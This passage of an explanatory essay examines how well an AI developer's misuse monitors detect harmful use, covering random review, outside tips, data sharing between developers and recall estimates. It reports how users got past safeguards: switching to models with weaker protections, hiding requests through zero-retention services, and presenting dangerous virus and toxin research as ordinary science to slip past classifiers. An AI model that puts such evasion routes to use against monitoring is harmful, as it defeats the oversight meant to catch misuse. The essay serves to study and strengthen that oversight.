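None of these researchers planted cases in a developer's live traffic. A company that did so would have to make the test accounts look real, with plausible histories and payments, or its monitor might catch them for the wrong reason. It would also have to remove them from its statistics.

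### Evidence from outside the monitor

If none of the measures in use can detect a failure, collecting more data from them won't reveal it. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) lists three ways such failures come to light in AI systems: someone adds a new monitor, the failure causes visible harm, or a person reviews the system's outputs directly.

*Random review of unflagged traffic* is the only one of a company's usual checks that doesn't depend on somebody's suspicions. It can reveal missed harm and kinds of harm that nobody had listed. But it takes a very large sample to put a low upper limit on the rate of a rare harm, and reviewers may not recognise harm when they read it. Even if a campaign appears in the sample, they will probably see only one or two of its conversations, which may look harmless. The review also intrudes heavily on privacy, since almost everyone whose conversations they read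 has done nothing wrong.

Outside reports can reveal harmful use that looks innocent in the traffic. Anthropic investigated a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks Russian influence. Of the nine influence operations in its September report, Anthropic found two through outside tips and seven through its own detection or investigations. These counts don't show what share of operations Anthropic detects, because the company chose which cases to publish and the total excludes operations that nobody found.

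A company could learn more by listing every confirmed outside report and recording whether its monitors had already found the offender. If outsiders reported 20 operations and the monitors had already found five of them, recall on operations of that kind would be about 25%. But many reports arrive only after somebody has suffered harm, and victims often don't know that an offender used AI, let alone which company's model. Staff also have to check for mistaken or malicious reports.

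*Sharing data between developers* helps when an offender uses several models. Anthropic found its second tip-based case, a campaign of fake grassroots posts in Kenya, after OpenAI told it about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform. The studio behind the fake dating profiles used Claude for conversations but other companies' models for images and suggested replies, so each developer could see only part of the operation.

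But sharing can expose private information about customers, and one company's mistake can get an innocent person banned from several services. Sharing also makes capture-recapture harder. If OpenAI gives Anthropic a list of offenders and Anthropic then finds them, the tip will increase the overlap between their lists and make the estimated total too low. Developers could avoid this by recording what each has found before they exchange lists.

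### Do few detections mean little misuse?

Anthropic says that only one of the misuse cases in its September report, a case of illicit distillation, involved its most capable models, Fable and the Mythos class. This could mean that people rarely misuse those models, or that Anthropic rarely detects the misuse.

Anthropic's own investigations provide good reasons to think that misuse of Fable and Mythos is rare. Its investigators were clearly able to find some offenders, because they found plenty of harm on the company's other models during the same period. Fable also has stronger safeguards, and there is direct evidence that these drove offenders elsewhere. Anthropic says the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities, gave up, and switched to an older Claude model and another company's model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. A researcher planning risky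 experiments with bird flu used only Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers on the stronger ones blocked such work. Fewer people are able to misuse Mythos, because it isn't available to the general public. Poor record-keeping is also less likely to have hidden misuse of Fable than of older models, because Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for its most capable models in June.

But the same report gives reasons to doubt that Anthropic would detect careful misuse. The platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude used a zero-retention service to hide their requests. Anthropic discovered the platform after a classifier blocked a grant application for work that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Anthropic banned the accounts involved, but the platform's users continued to reach Claude through zero-retention partners.

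Some of the research that worried Anthropic also passed its classifiers. One person used Opus 5 to write an entire grant application on how viruses related to smallpox evade the immune system. Two other projects, both on toxins, went ahead mostly unblocked because Anthropic had designed the classifier to stop novices making known weapons, not experts studying new compounds. All of this research could have had legitimate medical uses.

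The number of cases a company finds also depends on how hard it looks. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so this is weak evidence of widespread harm, but it shows how much activity a company can miss if it doesn't look.

The disagreement is largely about recall, the share of harmful campaigns that monitors find. Suppose you think a model is equally likely to have zero or ten serious campaigns, and the company then finds none. If its monitors have a 30% chance of finding each campaign, independently of the others, they would miss all ten only 2.8% of the time (0.7¹⁰), and the probability of ten campaigns falls from 50% to about 3%. If they have only a 1% chance of finding each one, they would miss all ten about 90% of the time, and the probability falls only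 to 47%.

The lack of cases is fairly good evidence that people rarely misuse Fable through openly harmful requests, since its safeguards target such requests and offenders have avoided the model. It is much weaker evidence that experts rarely misuse Fable by presenting harmful work as ordinary research. Anthropic could narrow the disagreement by planting such disguised requests in Fable's traffic and publishing how many its monitors and investigators find.
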